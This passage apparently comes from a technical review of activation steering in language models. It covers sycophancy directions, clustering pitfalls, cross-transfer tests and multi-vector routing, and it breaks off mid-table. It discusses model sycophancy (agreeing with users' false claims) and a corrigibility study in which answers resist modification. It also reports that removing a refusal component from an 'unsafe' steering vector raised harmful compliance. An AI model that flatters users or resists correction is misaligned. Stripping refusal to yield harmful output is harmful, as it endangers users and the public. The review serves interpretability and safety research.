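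Each behaviour's direction was the difference between the mean activation at the end of replies that showed the behaviour and the mean at the end of replies that did not. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. The similarity fell to about 0.07 at layer 25 and rose somewhat from layer 30. The direction for praise had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both at every layer. Four other models showed the same pattern.

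Classification changed with depth in a similar way. In the early layers of Llama 3.3 70B, the directions misclassified 42% of sycophantic agreements as genuine but almost never confused agreement with disagreement. In the late layers, they misclassified only 7% of sycophantic agreements as genuine.

These results are correlational. To test for causal effects, Vennemeyer and colleagues steered with each vector, one layer at a time. The table gives the average change across layers in percentage points, first for the intended behaviour and then for whichever of the other two changed more.

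| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

A single agreement direction could produce the effects on both kinds of agreement, even though they look very selective. Without steering, the model agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones, so the researchers added the sycophantic-agreement vector and subtracted the genuine-agreement vector. Adding a single agreement direction would raise agreement only with false claims, because agreement with true claims was already at its maximum. Subtracting it would mainly lower agreement with true claims, because agreement with false claims was already near zero.

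A harder test left more room for steering to change the answers. It used 2,451 prompts from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Before steering, 49.8% of Qwen3 30B's answers agreed with misinformation from the user and 6.2% agreed with true claims. Subtracting the sycophantic-agreement vector lowered these rates by 4.5 and 0.2 percentage points. Adding the genuine-agreement vector raised them by 0.9 and 2.9 points. The effects are small, but each vector mostly changed a different rate, which a single agreement direction would not easily produce.

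In SYCON-Bench, a user presses a false assumption over several turns. Adding the sycophantic-agreement vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement vector. But the two vectors increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

The case that praise is a separate behaviour is simpler, because its direction is nearly perpendicular to the others and the researchers varied it separately from correctness. However, they measured its steering effect on an artificial task, where the model completed a sentence about the user with an adjective. In Llama, the praise vector also changed one of the agreement rates by an average of 7.9 points.

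### A general truth signal

Two different directions for agreement would still not show that sycophantic agreement has a mechanism of its own. In these datasets, every sycophantic agreement is a false reply and every genuine agreement is a true one. Suppose activations contain a part a when the reply agrees with the user, and a perpendicular part t when the reply is true. If true and false replies are equally common among agreements and disagreements, the differences of means are proportional to

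sycophantic agreement: a − t

genuine agreement: a + t

and their cosine is (‖a‖² − ‖t‖²) / (‖a‖² + ‖t‖²).

At a cosine of 0.99, t is then 7% as long as a, and at 0.07 it is 93% as long. The two directions could therefore diverge simply because a truth signal grows through the layers, while the agreement signal stays the same for both.

The same account explains selective steering. Adding a − t pushes the model towards agreeing and towards a false reply. When the user's claim is false, both pushes favour repeating it, so sycophantic agreement rises. When the claim is true, the pushes oppose each other, and genuine agreement hardly changes. Vennemeyer and colleagues also found that steering stayed selective after they removed the other behaviours' directions. This account would predict that too, since a − t and a + t are perpendicular when a and t are equally long, so removing one leaves the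 other unchanged.

Some evidence supports a general signal of this kind. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the attention heads that responded most to a user's false belief overlapped with those that responded most to false statements in isolation, with a median overlap of 67% across twelve models. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, so they seem to help the model resist false claims. The model's accuracy on isolated statements stayed at about 70%, which suggests it has other ways to judge those.

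In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found less overlap. They trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on five other kinds of truth and tested them on sycophantic lies. The probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. But a single probe trained on all kinds of truth and lying together did well on each of them, so a shared direction exists even though the separately trained probes did not capture it.

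### Subtracting a mixed vector

The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a developer who wants to reduce sycophancy collects 1,000 pairs, each contrasting a reply that agrees with the user and one that disagrees. The user is right in 800 pairs and wrong in 200. If the group vectors g (genuine) and s (sycophantic) both have length 1, the pooled vector is

v = 0.8g + 0.2s

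If c is the cosine between g and s, subtracting v moves genuine agreement back by 0.8 + 0.2c and sycophantic agreement back by 0.2 + 0.8c. A value of 1 would undo the whole step from disagreeing to agreeing. The table uses the cosines that Vennemeyer and colleagues measured and assumes that each kind of agreement responds along its own vector.

| Vector subtracted | Cosine between g and s | Genuine agreement moves back by | Sycophantic agreement moves back by |
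|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, early layer | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Pooled, layer 25 | 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| Sycophantic pairs only, layer 25 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

At layer 25, the pooled vector mostly suppresses correct agreement. To undo sycophantic agreement completely, the developer would have to multiply the vector by 3.9, which would move correct agreement back by more than three times its full step. The model might then start telling users they are wrong when they are right. Reversal does not occur here because it would require a cosine below −0.25.

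Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steered Llama 3 8B Instruct with a vector of this kind, the average activation for disagreement minus the average for agreement. The dataset covered both sides of 25 topics, including matters of taste (cats or dogs) and established facts (a round or flat Earth). On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, steering reduced agreement by 89%. Agreement with correct factual statements started at a similar rate but fell by only 14%, so the vector was fairly selective, although it reduced both kinds of agreement.

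The steering did worse outside the setting used to build it. The original prompt asked the model to talk like a friend in a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt, the model agreed with both sides of a topic only 5% of the time, so there was little sycophancy to remove. But steering at half the original strength still cut the model's agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70%.

Buchan also found that activations for sycophantic and factual agreement varied along largely different directions, but the steering vector overlapped about equally with both. The difference in directions may partly reflect subject matter, because most of the sycophantic topics were matters of taste. Even so, a model can represent two kinds of agreement differently without the pooled vector being specific to either.

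A vector built only from opinions might do less harm to factual accuracy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) built the standard sycophancy vector from about 2,000 opinion-survey pairs and subtracted it in Qwen 3 32B. The model still gave the correct fact in response to all 16 claims they tried, eight true and eight false. The test was small, and the grader checked whether each answer contained the correct fact, not whether it agreed with the user.

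### Facts and opinions

Sycophantic agreement may itself divide into giving in on facts and giving in on opinions. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested this with short conversations in which the user objects to the assistant's first reply. In the factual version, the assistant has corrected an error, such as a claim that the Nile flows from the Atlantic. In the opinion version, it has responded neutrally to a strong opinion. The reply to the objection shows whether the model gives in.

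They compared three ways of learning directions. Logistic-regression probes use the direction that best classifies the replies, steering vectors use the difference of means, and linear discriminant analysis uses the axis that best separates the classes relative to the spread within them. The table shows results for each type of sycophancy using a probe or vector built from the same type and from the other type.

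| Model | Type tested | Probe AUROC: same type / other type / both | Range of steering effect: same type / other type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Factual | 0.98 / 0.87 / 0.98 | 68 / 64 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | Opinion | 0.93 / 0.91 / 0.95 | 80 / 82 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual | 0.91 / 0.70 / 0.92 | 22 / 11 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinion | 0.92 / 0.61 / 0.92 | 59 / 19 points |

In Gemma, the two steering vectors had a cosine of 0.84 and were almost interchangeable. In Llama, the cosine was −0.11 and each vector worked much better on its own type of sycophancy. The steering results are causal evidence that the division between the two types matters in Llama but hardly matters in Gemma.

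The probe results are only correlational, and the wording of the replies may explain much of them. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 0.97 and 0.91 for Gemma and 0.88 and 0.84 for Llama. Even in Llama, one probe trained on both types matched the specialised probes. The discriminant analysis separated the replies cleanly in both models, but this adds little evidence because, like Braun's classifiers, the analysis had more dimensions than examples.

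As with refusal, Llama's low cosine does not establish separate mechanisms. Kelkar and colleagues found that vectors for critical roles such as Skeptic and Judge had cosines below 0.17 in size with the sycophancy vector. These vectors still achieved, on average, 68% of its effect in one model and 98% in the other. (In the second model, random vectors also reduced sycophancy, so part of the effect was not specific to any direction.)

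Pandey reports nearly perpendicular directions for factual sycophancy and opinion agreement, even though the two behaviours involve many of the same attention heads. But the factual direction comes from comparing prompts where the user is wrong with prompts where the user is right, while the opinion direction comes from comparing agreement with disagreement. These comparisons could give different directions even if the model had only one mechanism for agreeing.

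Baez and colleagues also compared a combined vector with two separate vectors in Llama. They searched for the lowest sycophancy rate that kept unclear answers below a set limit. The combined vector reached 11% on facts and 14% on opinions, while the separate vectors reached 9% and 7%. But two vectors have two adjustable strengths, so the search covered more settings, which could lower the best rate even if the types were not real groups.

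### Three modes from personality traits

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, propose dividing sycophancy by motive. They used traits from HEXACO, a psychological model of personality, to write three personas. One agrees to keep a relationship warm, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict. Gemma 2 9B played each persona, and a neutral one, in 948 situations involving social pressure. For each situation, they subtracted the neutral persona's activation from each sycophantic persona's activation, which removed the situation's contribution.

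At layer 18, a clustering algorithm recovered the five personas perfectly, while a language model that read only the replies identified the right one 57.8% of the time. Jain and colleagues take this as evidence of internal differences that aren't visible in the text. But every example of a given persona began with the same persona description, which could produce the clusters by itself, like the shared task templates in the over-refusal data.

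The researchers addressed this with 80 situations without a persona prompt. A new classifier distinguished the three modes with 96.7% accuracy. However, each mode had its own kind of situation, such as a vulnerable friend, a chance of promotion or a hostile colleague, so the classifier may have recognised the situation instead of the mode. Cosine similarities between the directions found with and without personas were only 0.08 to 0.12.

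Jain and colleagues also ran causal tests, which gave little support for separate mechanisms:

- **Ablation:** They removed up to 32 directions associated with a mode and measured the change in the model's next-token predictions. On a scale from 0 (the effect of removing random directions) to 1 (the effect of erasing the layer's output), no mode scored above 0.07.
- **Injection:** Adding eight directions to neutral runs recovered an average of 98% of the shift for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. The last two averages are unreliable, because their standard deviations exceeded 200 percentage points.
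- **Attention heads:** Of 96 heads, 26 mattered more for the warmth persona than for the others. None mattered selectively for approval-seeking or conflict avoidance.

The evidence for distinct modes is therefore mostly correlational. Jain and colleagues call the modes hypotheses and did not test whether steering could turn one into another. Even if the modes are real, averaging them might do little harm. The modes' average directions had pairwise cosines of 0.63 to 0.87, so if those vectors were equally long, the pooled vector would have a cosine of at least 0.87 with each.

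### Categories chosen in advance

All three studies began with categories the researchers had defined. A method that learns from labels can show that activations contain a distinction, but not that unlabelled data would divide in the same way. Jain and colleagues used clustering without labels, but their persona prompts had already built the groups into the data.

Baez and colleagues' results show that a model's activations can distinguish two types of conversation without containing a separate direction for sycophancy in each. In Gemma, a probe separated factual conversations, such as one about the Nile, from opinion conversations, such as one about modern art, with an AUROC of at least 0.99, whether or not the model gave in. Yet a steering vector built from either type worked about equally well on both.

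Even if a probe can detect a distinction within sycophancy, that distinction may not be useful for steering. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) reports a probe on the residual stream of Gemma 3 4B that detected sycophantic replies with 99.6% accuracy. Steering along such probe directions had inconsistent effects. Steering a small set of attention heads worked better, lowering the sycophancy rate in Llama 3.2 3B from 51.7% to 25.0%.

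Some apparent separability is also overfitting. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that predicts, before the model replies, whether it will abandon a correct answer. The direction scored 0.81 in a small Qwen pilot and 0.71 in Llama on the examples used to build it, but at best 0.58 and 0.55 on new questions. These models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so larger ones may differ. Vennemeyer and colleagues and Baez and colleagues instead recorded activations after the reply, when its words already reveal whether the model gave in.

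The choice of categories also affects which directions a study finds. Ying and colleagues isolated some truth directions that worked across all their datasets and others that worked on only one. In the same model, a researcher may therefore find a shared direction by starting with broad categories or several directions by starting with narrow ones.

The objection is weaker against steering results. If two vectors reliably change different behaviours, treating those behaviours as one is a mistake, regardless of where the categories came from. Vennemeyer and colleagues' evidence on praise and Baez and colleagues' results for Llama support that limited claim. These results do not show that the same groups exist in a typical sycophancy dataset. The dataset Panickssery and colleagues used consists of opinion questions, with no praise or false claims about established facts, so it cannot be divided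 into Vennemeyer and colleagues' three categories.

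## How can hidden groups be found and told apart from noise?

Clustering algorithms can look for groups that nobody has labelled, whereas the sycophancy studies started from predefined categories. But the algorithms return clusters even when the data contain no groups. Researchers have reported several steering directions for corrigibility and for visual tasks, though answer format or noise could explain much of both results. The strongest test available is to steer each candidate group with every group's vector and compare the effects.

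### Why k-means splits a single cloud

The most common clustering algorithm, k-means, needs the number of clusters, k, in advance. It places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. With k = 2, it returns two clusters even when the data has only one.

Suppose 100 numbers come from one normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A clustering algorithm splits them near the middle, and the two halves average about −0.8 and 0.8. The standard deviation within each half is only about 0.6, so a t-test gives t ≈ 13. A t-value that large would be overwhelming evidence of a difference if someone had chosen the groups without looking at the numbers.

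Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) report in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* that testing clusters in this way produces an extremely high rate of false positives, even when researchers define the clusters on one dataset and test them on another. In the example, if a researcher applied the cut from the first 100 numbers to 100 new ones, the averages on the two sides would again differ by about 1.6.

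Their corrected test accounts for using the same data to form and compare the clusters. It measures how unusual the difference is among datasets that would have produced the same clusters. They designed it for hierarchical clustering, which starts with every example as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) provides a version for k-means, and *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) provides one for a single feature, such as one number in an activation. A significant result still wouldn't prove that the groups are distinct, because a gradual change across the data would also make the cluster averages differ.

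A single cloud can even produce group vectors that look unrelated. Suppose every activation difference contains the same behaviour vector b, of length 1, and the differences also vary along a perpendicular direction with standard deviation s. If that is the direction of greatest variation and there are enough data, k-means with k = 2 cuts the cloud across it. The two group vectors are then b plus or minus 0.8s along that direction, and their cosine is

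(1 − 0.64s²) / (1 + 0.64s²)

| Standard deviation s | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the group vectors | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.00 | −0.44 |

If the behaviour depends only on b, the pooled vector is right for every example in all four columns.

### What each method clusters

| Method | Input | What the clusters may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| k-means on activations | One activation per example | Topic, task or prompt template |
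| k-means or hierarchical clustering on activation differences | One difference per pair | A direction that some pairs share, including an answer letter |
| Blocks in a matrix of cosines | One average difference per template or kind of request | Templates or kinds whose averages agree |
| Sparse autoencoder trained on differences | One difference per pair | Recurring components, several of them in each difference |
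| Mixture of local regions | One activation per token | Particular words or broad themes |

Clustering activations mostly groups them by what the text is about, as with the tasks in the over-refusal data. *IDEEA* clusters the positive and negative activations of each attention head separately, and must then choose which clusters to match. Clustering the differences between paired activations is a more direct way to look for hidden groups, because subtraction removes whatever the two members of a pair share, though it does not remove the answer letter or anything else that changes with the behaviour.

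*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible model than k-means. Each region has a centre and ten directions along which its activations vary most, so the model can treat a stretched cloud of activations as one region where k-means might cut it in two. K-means supplies the starting centres, and training then adjusts the centres and directions together.

Researchers fitted sets of 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to 100 million activations from ordinary text. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", and others were broad, such as one for films. As the number of regions increased, a larger share of Gemma 2 2B's regions were narrow, while most of Llama 3.1 8B's stayed broad even at 32,000. The number and kind of regions therefore depend on the model and the researcher's settings. A single theme, such as emotions, also spanned several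 neighbouring regions.

These regions show where activations lie, but not what changes when a model refuses. A researcher could look for groups in refusal by computing a refusal vector within each region and comparing the vectors, or by fitting the mixture to activation differences instead.

### Several directions for corrigibility

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) make the clearest claim of hidden groups in a safety-related behaviour. They used multiple-choice questions in which one option accepts modification and the other resists it. At layer 10 of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, they ran k-means on the activations for the resisting option and computed a vector from each cluster to the corresponding activations for the accepting option. These vectors pointed well away from the pooled vector and formed clumps of their own. The paper plots the cosines but does not list their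 values.

The answer letters could produce this pattern. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations for multiple-choice questions separate by letter, so k-means may have split the answers into those ending in A and those ending in B. The clusters' vectors would then form two clumps on opposite sides of the pooled vector. Raval and colleagues shuffled the options, but that does not stop k-means from splitting on the letters. They found clearer clusters for their four multiple-choice behaviours than for four traits expressed in free text, such as humour. We would expect this difference if the letters were responsible.

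Their own explanation is that the activations lie on a curved surface, where the best direction changes from place to place. This would not require separate groups either, since k-means would divide a continuous surface into pieces with different directions.

Their steering method follows the curve by converting an activation into 20 curved coordinates, taking a fixed step in those coordinates and converting the result back. The step's direction in activation space therefore depends on where it starts. For corrigibility, the distribution of cosines between these directions and the pooled direction had several peaks. But these peaks describe the conversion fitted to the data, which would adapt to clusters of answer letters as readily as to clusters of behaviour.

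The changing direction also didn't help with corrigibility in this model. The curved method raised the probability of the accepting option by at most 17 percentage points, while an ordinary vector raised it by 21. The curved method did much better than the ordinary vector on power-seeking (47 points against 16) and on corrigibility in a second model, Phi-3.5-mini (93 against 2). None of these comparisons used the clusters' own vectors, so they don't test whether the clusters matter.

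### Clusters in vision-language tasks

In *MAST*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model that answers questions about images. They divided the examples for each of four tasks into five clusters, using activations from the prompt alone, and represented each cluster by its medoid, the most central example. For every example, they also computed the difference in activations between a correct and an incorrect answer.

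| Task | Average cosine between the five medoids' differences | Average cosine between cluster directions and the task's mean direction |
|---|---|---|
| Judging distance | 0.030 | 0.418 |
| Judging depth | 0.055 | 0.364 |
| Spatial relations | 0.223 | 0.576 |
| Counting | 0.356 | 0.654 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the clusters need conflicting directions that nearly cancel when averaged. Their method, which combines the directions of the clusters closest to each question, raised average accuracy from 50.9% to 68.0%. A standard pooled vector gave 49.7%.

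The low cosines between medoids are weaker evidence of differences between clusters than they look, because each medoid is a single example, noise included. If all examples shared one direction and each one's noise were 5.7 times as long as the shared component, two examples would have an average cosine of 0.03. Low cosines are common in text datasets, where the directional agreement of 0.19 to 0.48 that Braun and colleagues measured implies average cosines of roughly 0.04 to 0.23 between single examples. The evidence lacks a comparison between two examples from the same cluster. If their cosine is also about 0.03, differences between clusters do not explain the low values.

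In spatial relations, one medoid had cosines of −0.08 to −0.40 with the other four, which is too far below zero for independent noise in 4,096 dimensions to explain easily. The answers themselves might still be the cause. If the correct answer is "above" in one example and "below" in another, the two examples' activation differences will tend to point in opposite directions.

The clusters were not compact either. Their Davies–Bouldin index was 1.8 to 2.1, so the spreads of a cluster and its most similar neighbour typically add up to about twice the distance between their centres. Chen and colleagues also report that the nearest medoid always belonged to the right task when they searched within one task, but this was guaranteed because every medoid in the search came from that task.

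### Grouping instruction pairs

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing a minority group improves the pooled vector. (Rank-1 steering means steering with one vector.) The study covered 20 concepts in each of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, for 60 combinations of model and concept. The concepts included hallucination, sycophancy and evil, as well as harmless ones such as a fixation on the sea.

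For each concept, GPT-5 wrote five pairs of instructions, one asking for the concept and one against it. The model answered 100 questions under each instruction, giving 500 activation differences per concept. Robertson and colleagues then searched for the best layer and multiplier, while another language model scored the steered answers on a scale up to 100.

They argue that a single good vector usually exists and that the hard part is finding the right settings. When they tried only the 15 layers where the differences agreed most, they needed an average of 8.2 trials instead of 13.7 to come within 5% of the best score, and the best score hardly changed.

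To find out why some concepts remain difficult, they measured how the activation differences disagree:

granularity = (average cosine between differences on the same question) / (average cosine between all differences)

A granularity well above 1 means that the instruction pairs give similar directions on any one question, but those directions change between questions. Concepts with higher granularity had lower best scores (correlation −0.46). Across the 60 cases, granularity ranged only from 0.73 to 1.30, so agreement within a question was at most 30% higher than agreement overall. Values can fall below 1 because some differences from separate questions share the same instructions.

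Robertson and colleagues attribute 42% of the variation in direction to the question, and conclude that one vector cannot represent what different questions need. With only five instruction pairs, however, the question would account for about 20% of the variation through noise alone. The rest could reflect different directions for the concept, or just the topic of each question.

Robertson and colleagues looked for groups among the five instruction pairs. At each layer, they averaged each pair's activation differences over the 100 questions and calculated the cosines between the five averages. If some pairs have averages that are similar to one another but not to the rest, the 5 × 5 matrix of cosines has blocks of high values. They kept the largest set of pairs whose cosines with one another all exceeded 0.7, dropped the other pairs and averaged again.

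The rule worked best for hallucination in Gemma 2 2B. At nearly every layer where it removed anything, it removed the same two pairs, and the best score rose by 3.19 points. At the same layer and multiplier, the new vector scored higher in 67% of comparisons, by an average of 0.76 points. The removed pairs had been making the text incoherent at high multipliers.

In Gemma 3 27B, the matrix for hallucination also had blocks, but two other pairs stood apart. Dropping them lowered the score by 1.34 points at equal settings. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the larger model tolerated the unusual pairs and benefited from their variety. The matrix alone therefore could not show whether to drop the minority pairs.

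They added a pilot test of ten comparisons at equal settings. The smaller set passed only if coherence did not fall and its advantage grew with the multiplier. Only 6 of the 60 cases passed, and their gains ranged from 0 to 1.6 points, except for hallucination in Gemma 2 2B.

This is good evidence that visible blocks often have little practical importance. It is weaker evidence about hidden groups of requests, because the blocks consisted of differently worded instructions, all applied to the same questions. Dropping a minority is also the opposite of giving it its own vector. If the minority were a rare kind of harmful request, dropping it could make the vector work worse on the requests that matter most for safety.

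### Components of an "unsafe" vector

A sparse autoencoder can place an example in more than one group. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, trained small autoencoders on activation differences between unsafe and safe answers. The answers were unpaired, so they matched each activation from an unsafe answer with the most similar one from a safe answer and took the difference. The autoencoders then approximated each difference as a weighted sum of about four of 16 components, with no negative weights.

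To interpret each component, the researchers steered the model with it and asked GPT-5.4 how the answers had changed. Most of the components that passed their filters concerned topics such as hacking, explosives, human trafficking and disinformation. Others made the model describe a request as illegal or withhold details, so part of the "unsafe" vector pushed the model towards refusal.

An intervention supports that interpretation. In Qwen2.5 7B at layer 13, the average score for harmful compliance on the StrongREJECT benchmark was 0.018 without steering, 0.057 with the pooled vector, and 0.352 after Hiramatsu and colleagues removed a refusal component from that vector. In Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15, the corresponding scores were 0.015, 0.014 and 0.084. Effects at the later layers were small.

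Part of the pooled vector therefore counteracted the rest. This does not show that the examples form groups, since one unsafe answer can contain both a warning and harmful instructions.

The number of components that pass the filters depends on how many are available, so it is not a count of groups either. In one Qwen layer, 7 of 16 components passed, 8 of 32, 18 of 64, and 33 of 128. A second random seed gave broadly similar themes but different numbers, and Hiramatsu and colleagues state that the decomposition is not unique. As a control, they put randomly chosen activation differences through the same filters. Across all datasets, models and layers, 13 of these passed, compared with 36 components from the autoencoder. The autoencoder therefore added something, but the filters alone could make some arbitrary vectors look meaningful.

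### Checks before steering

The easiest check is to repeat the clustering with other random seeds and on separate halves of the data. Clustering each half gives a rule for assigning examples to clusters, and the researcher applies both rules to a third set. The adjusted Rand index measures how well the assignments agree, with 1 for identical clusters and about 0 for chance. Low agreement is a good reason to discard the clusters, but high agreement is not enough to accept them, because k-means will split a single stretched cloud of points in the same place every time.

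Dividing the examples at random into groups of the same sizes shows how much the group vectors differ through sampling noise alone. But k-means is designed to make groups as different as possible, so its clusters will usually differ more than random groups even when the data have no distinct subgroups.

Simulated data give a fairer comparison. The researcher draws examples from a single normal cloud with the same average and covariance as the real differences, runs k-means on them and computes the cosines between the resulting vectors. In the earlier example with s = 1.25, random halves would have a cosine near 1, but the real and simulated clusters would both have a cosine near 0, so the researcher would correctly find no evidence of groups.

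The next step is to compare the clusters with every known property of the examples, such as topic, prompt template, answer letter and length. If a cluster closely matches one of these, the researcher can hold that property fixed and cluster again. For multiple-choice data, this means presenting every question with the options in both orders. A cluster that matches a topic may still be a real group, but clustering alone cannot show whether it is.

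Researchers can test whether clustering would detect a real hidden group by planting one in the data, like the planted topic in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. For example, they could add a shared direction to 10% of the activation differences and check whether the clustering recovers those examples.

### The cross-transfer test

A cross-transfer table shows how steering with each group's vector changes behaviour in every group. The researcher builds the vectors from one part of the data and measures behaviour on the rest. The invented numbers below are percentage-point increases in refusal on two equally large groups of harmful requests, A and B, in three imaginary models.

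| Vector added (invented data) | Model 1: A / B | Model 2: A / B | Model 3: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's vector | 30 / 10 | 30 / 2 | 30 / −14 |
| B's vector | 28 / 12 | 4 / 24 | −10 / 24 |
| Pooled vector | 29 / 11 | 17 / 13 | 10 / 5 |

In Model 1, both vectors work about equally well, but group B is harder to steer. A researcher who tested each vector only on its own group would see increases of 30 and 12 points and might wrongly conclude that B's vector was worse. In Model 2, each vector works almost only on its own group, and the pooled vector is diluted. In Model 3, each vector lowers refusal in the other group, although the pooled vector still raises it slightly in both.

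One number can summarise how much a group benefits from its own vector:

specificity = ½ × [(A's vector on A − B's vector on A) + (B's vector on B − A's vector on B)]

The result is 2 points for Model 1, 24 for Model 2 and 39 for Model 3. With 200 test requests per group, sampling alone gives each result a standard error of up to about 3.5 points, so Model 1 shows no reliable sign of separate groups. Repeating the procedure with random partitions would show how much specificity to expect by chance.

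Splitting the data along a direction that does not affect behaviour would also give a specificity near zero, even if the group vectors were perpendicular, so the test avoids the main weakness of judging clusters by their cosines. The vectors should have equal lengths, and the researcher should try several multipliers, because steering strong enough to make the model refuse everything would hide any specificity.

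Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) provide a real example in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, then steered the models to mention the hint in their written reasoning. They tested vectors from each of four kinds of hint on all four kinds, and vectors from each of three question sets on all three sets.

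In Gemma 3 12B, the results resembled Model 1. Vectors did not work much better on their own kind of hint than on others, and the size of the effect depended mainly on where the researchers applied the vector. In Qwen 3.5 9B, vectors from all three question sets increased mentions of the hint on one set, GPQA, even when they had no such effect on the set they came from. A group's vector can therefore contain a useful direction even if it fails on its own group.

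Cosine similarity alone would have suggested more division between the question sets. In Gemma 3 12B, the vector from one set had low cosine similarity with the vectors from the other two but still worked on their questions. It came from an earlier layer, which may explain the low similarity.

The test should also cover the tasks people will use the vector for. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that the effects of vectors for writing style changed considerably when the task became summarising or writing emails. A table built only from multiple-choice questions could miss such changes.

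High specificity would justify giving the groups separate vectors. A claim about separate mechanisms would also require tracing the components that carry each vector's effect, because the starting activation can change that effect too.

None of the clustering studies reports a cross-transfer table for groups it discovered in refusal, over-refusal or sycophancy data. The closest results come from Baez and colleagues, who chose their two types of sycophancy in advance. Applying the formula to their steering ranges gives a specificity of 25.5 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 1 point in Gemma 3 12B.

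## How does steering with several directions work?

To steer with several directions, a researcher divides the training examples into groups, computes a vector for each group, and sets a rule for choosing which vectors to add based on the current activation. Several methods of this kind did better than a pooled vector in their developers' tests. But the gains vary widely between models and often depend on settings that the data do not determine, such as the number of clusters.

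### Groups, vectors and routing

With K groups and group vectors v₁ to v_K, these methods replace an activation h with

h′ = h + α [w₁(h) v₁ + w₂(h) v₂ + … + w_K(h) v_K]

The routing rule sets the weights. Hard routing gives one group a weight of 1 and the others 0. Soft routing gives every group some weight, and the weights add up to 1. Gating sets each group's weight separately, so an input can receive several vectors or none.

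Steering with the pooled vector is the same as soft routing where each group's weight is its share of the data, regardless of the input.

Routing has to be accurate enough to improve on those fixed weights. Suppose two groups have vectors of length 1 with cosine c, and each group responds along its own vector. The pooled vector pushes a group with share p of the data by p + (1 − p)c. If hard routing sends a fraction q of that group's inputs to the right vector and the rest to the other, the average push is q + (1 − q)c, which is larger only when q is larger than p. Routing must be right more than 90% of the time to improve steering for a group that makes up 90% of the data, but only more than 10% of the time for the remaining group.

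In the earlier reversal example, the shares were 70% and 30%, the cosine was −0.5, and the pooled vector pushed the rare group by −0.05. A routing rule that is right 80% of the time would raise the average push to 0.7 in both groups. However, the fifth of requests that were misrouted would each get a push of −0.5, which is clearly in the wrong direction.

Four methods cover most of the design choices. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced ACT, an early method for making models more truthful. *IDEEA* uses hard routing inside individual attention heads. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (CHaRS; Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) uses soft routing. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduced adaptive multi-principle steering, which starts from labelled safety principles instead of clusters.

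| Method | Groups | Vector for each group | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Clusters of activation differences, one difference per question | Weights of a classifier trained on the cluster | Adds every vector, with a strength that depends on the activation |
| *IDEEA* | Clusters of positive and of negative activations, found separately | Difference between two matched cluster centres | Hard |
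| CHaRS | Clusters of positive and of negative activations, found separately | Differences between cluster centres, weighted by a matching plan | Soft |
| Adaptive multi-principle steering | 20 labelled safety principles | Difference between safe and unsafe averages | Gating |

### Two clusters with numbers

The earlier toy model with two refusal mechanisms shows how the routing rules differ. Answered requests average (5, 0, 0) for hacking and (−5, 0, 0) for drugs. The group vectors are (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), and the model refuses each kind of request only when its own vector is added at full length.

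Take a new request with the activation (1, 0, 0). It lies 4 from the hacking average and 6 from the drug average, so hard routing adds the hacking vector. Soft routing often uses a Gaussian kernel, which turns each distance d into a weight:

weight ∝ exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The bandwidth σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. With σ = 2, the two values are exp(−16/8) = 0.135 and exp(−36/8) = 0.011. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.92 and 0.08, so the added vector is (0, 1.85, 0.15).

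| Routing | Vector added at (4, 0, 0) | Vector added at (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None (pooled vector) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Hard | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
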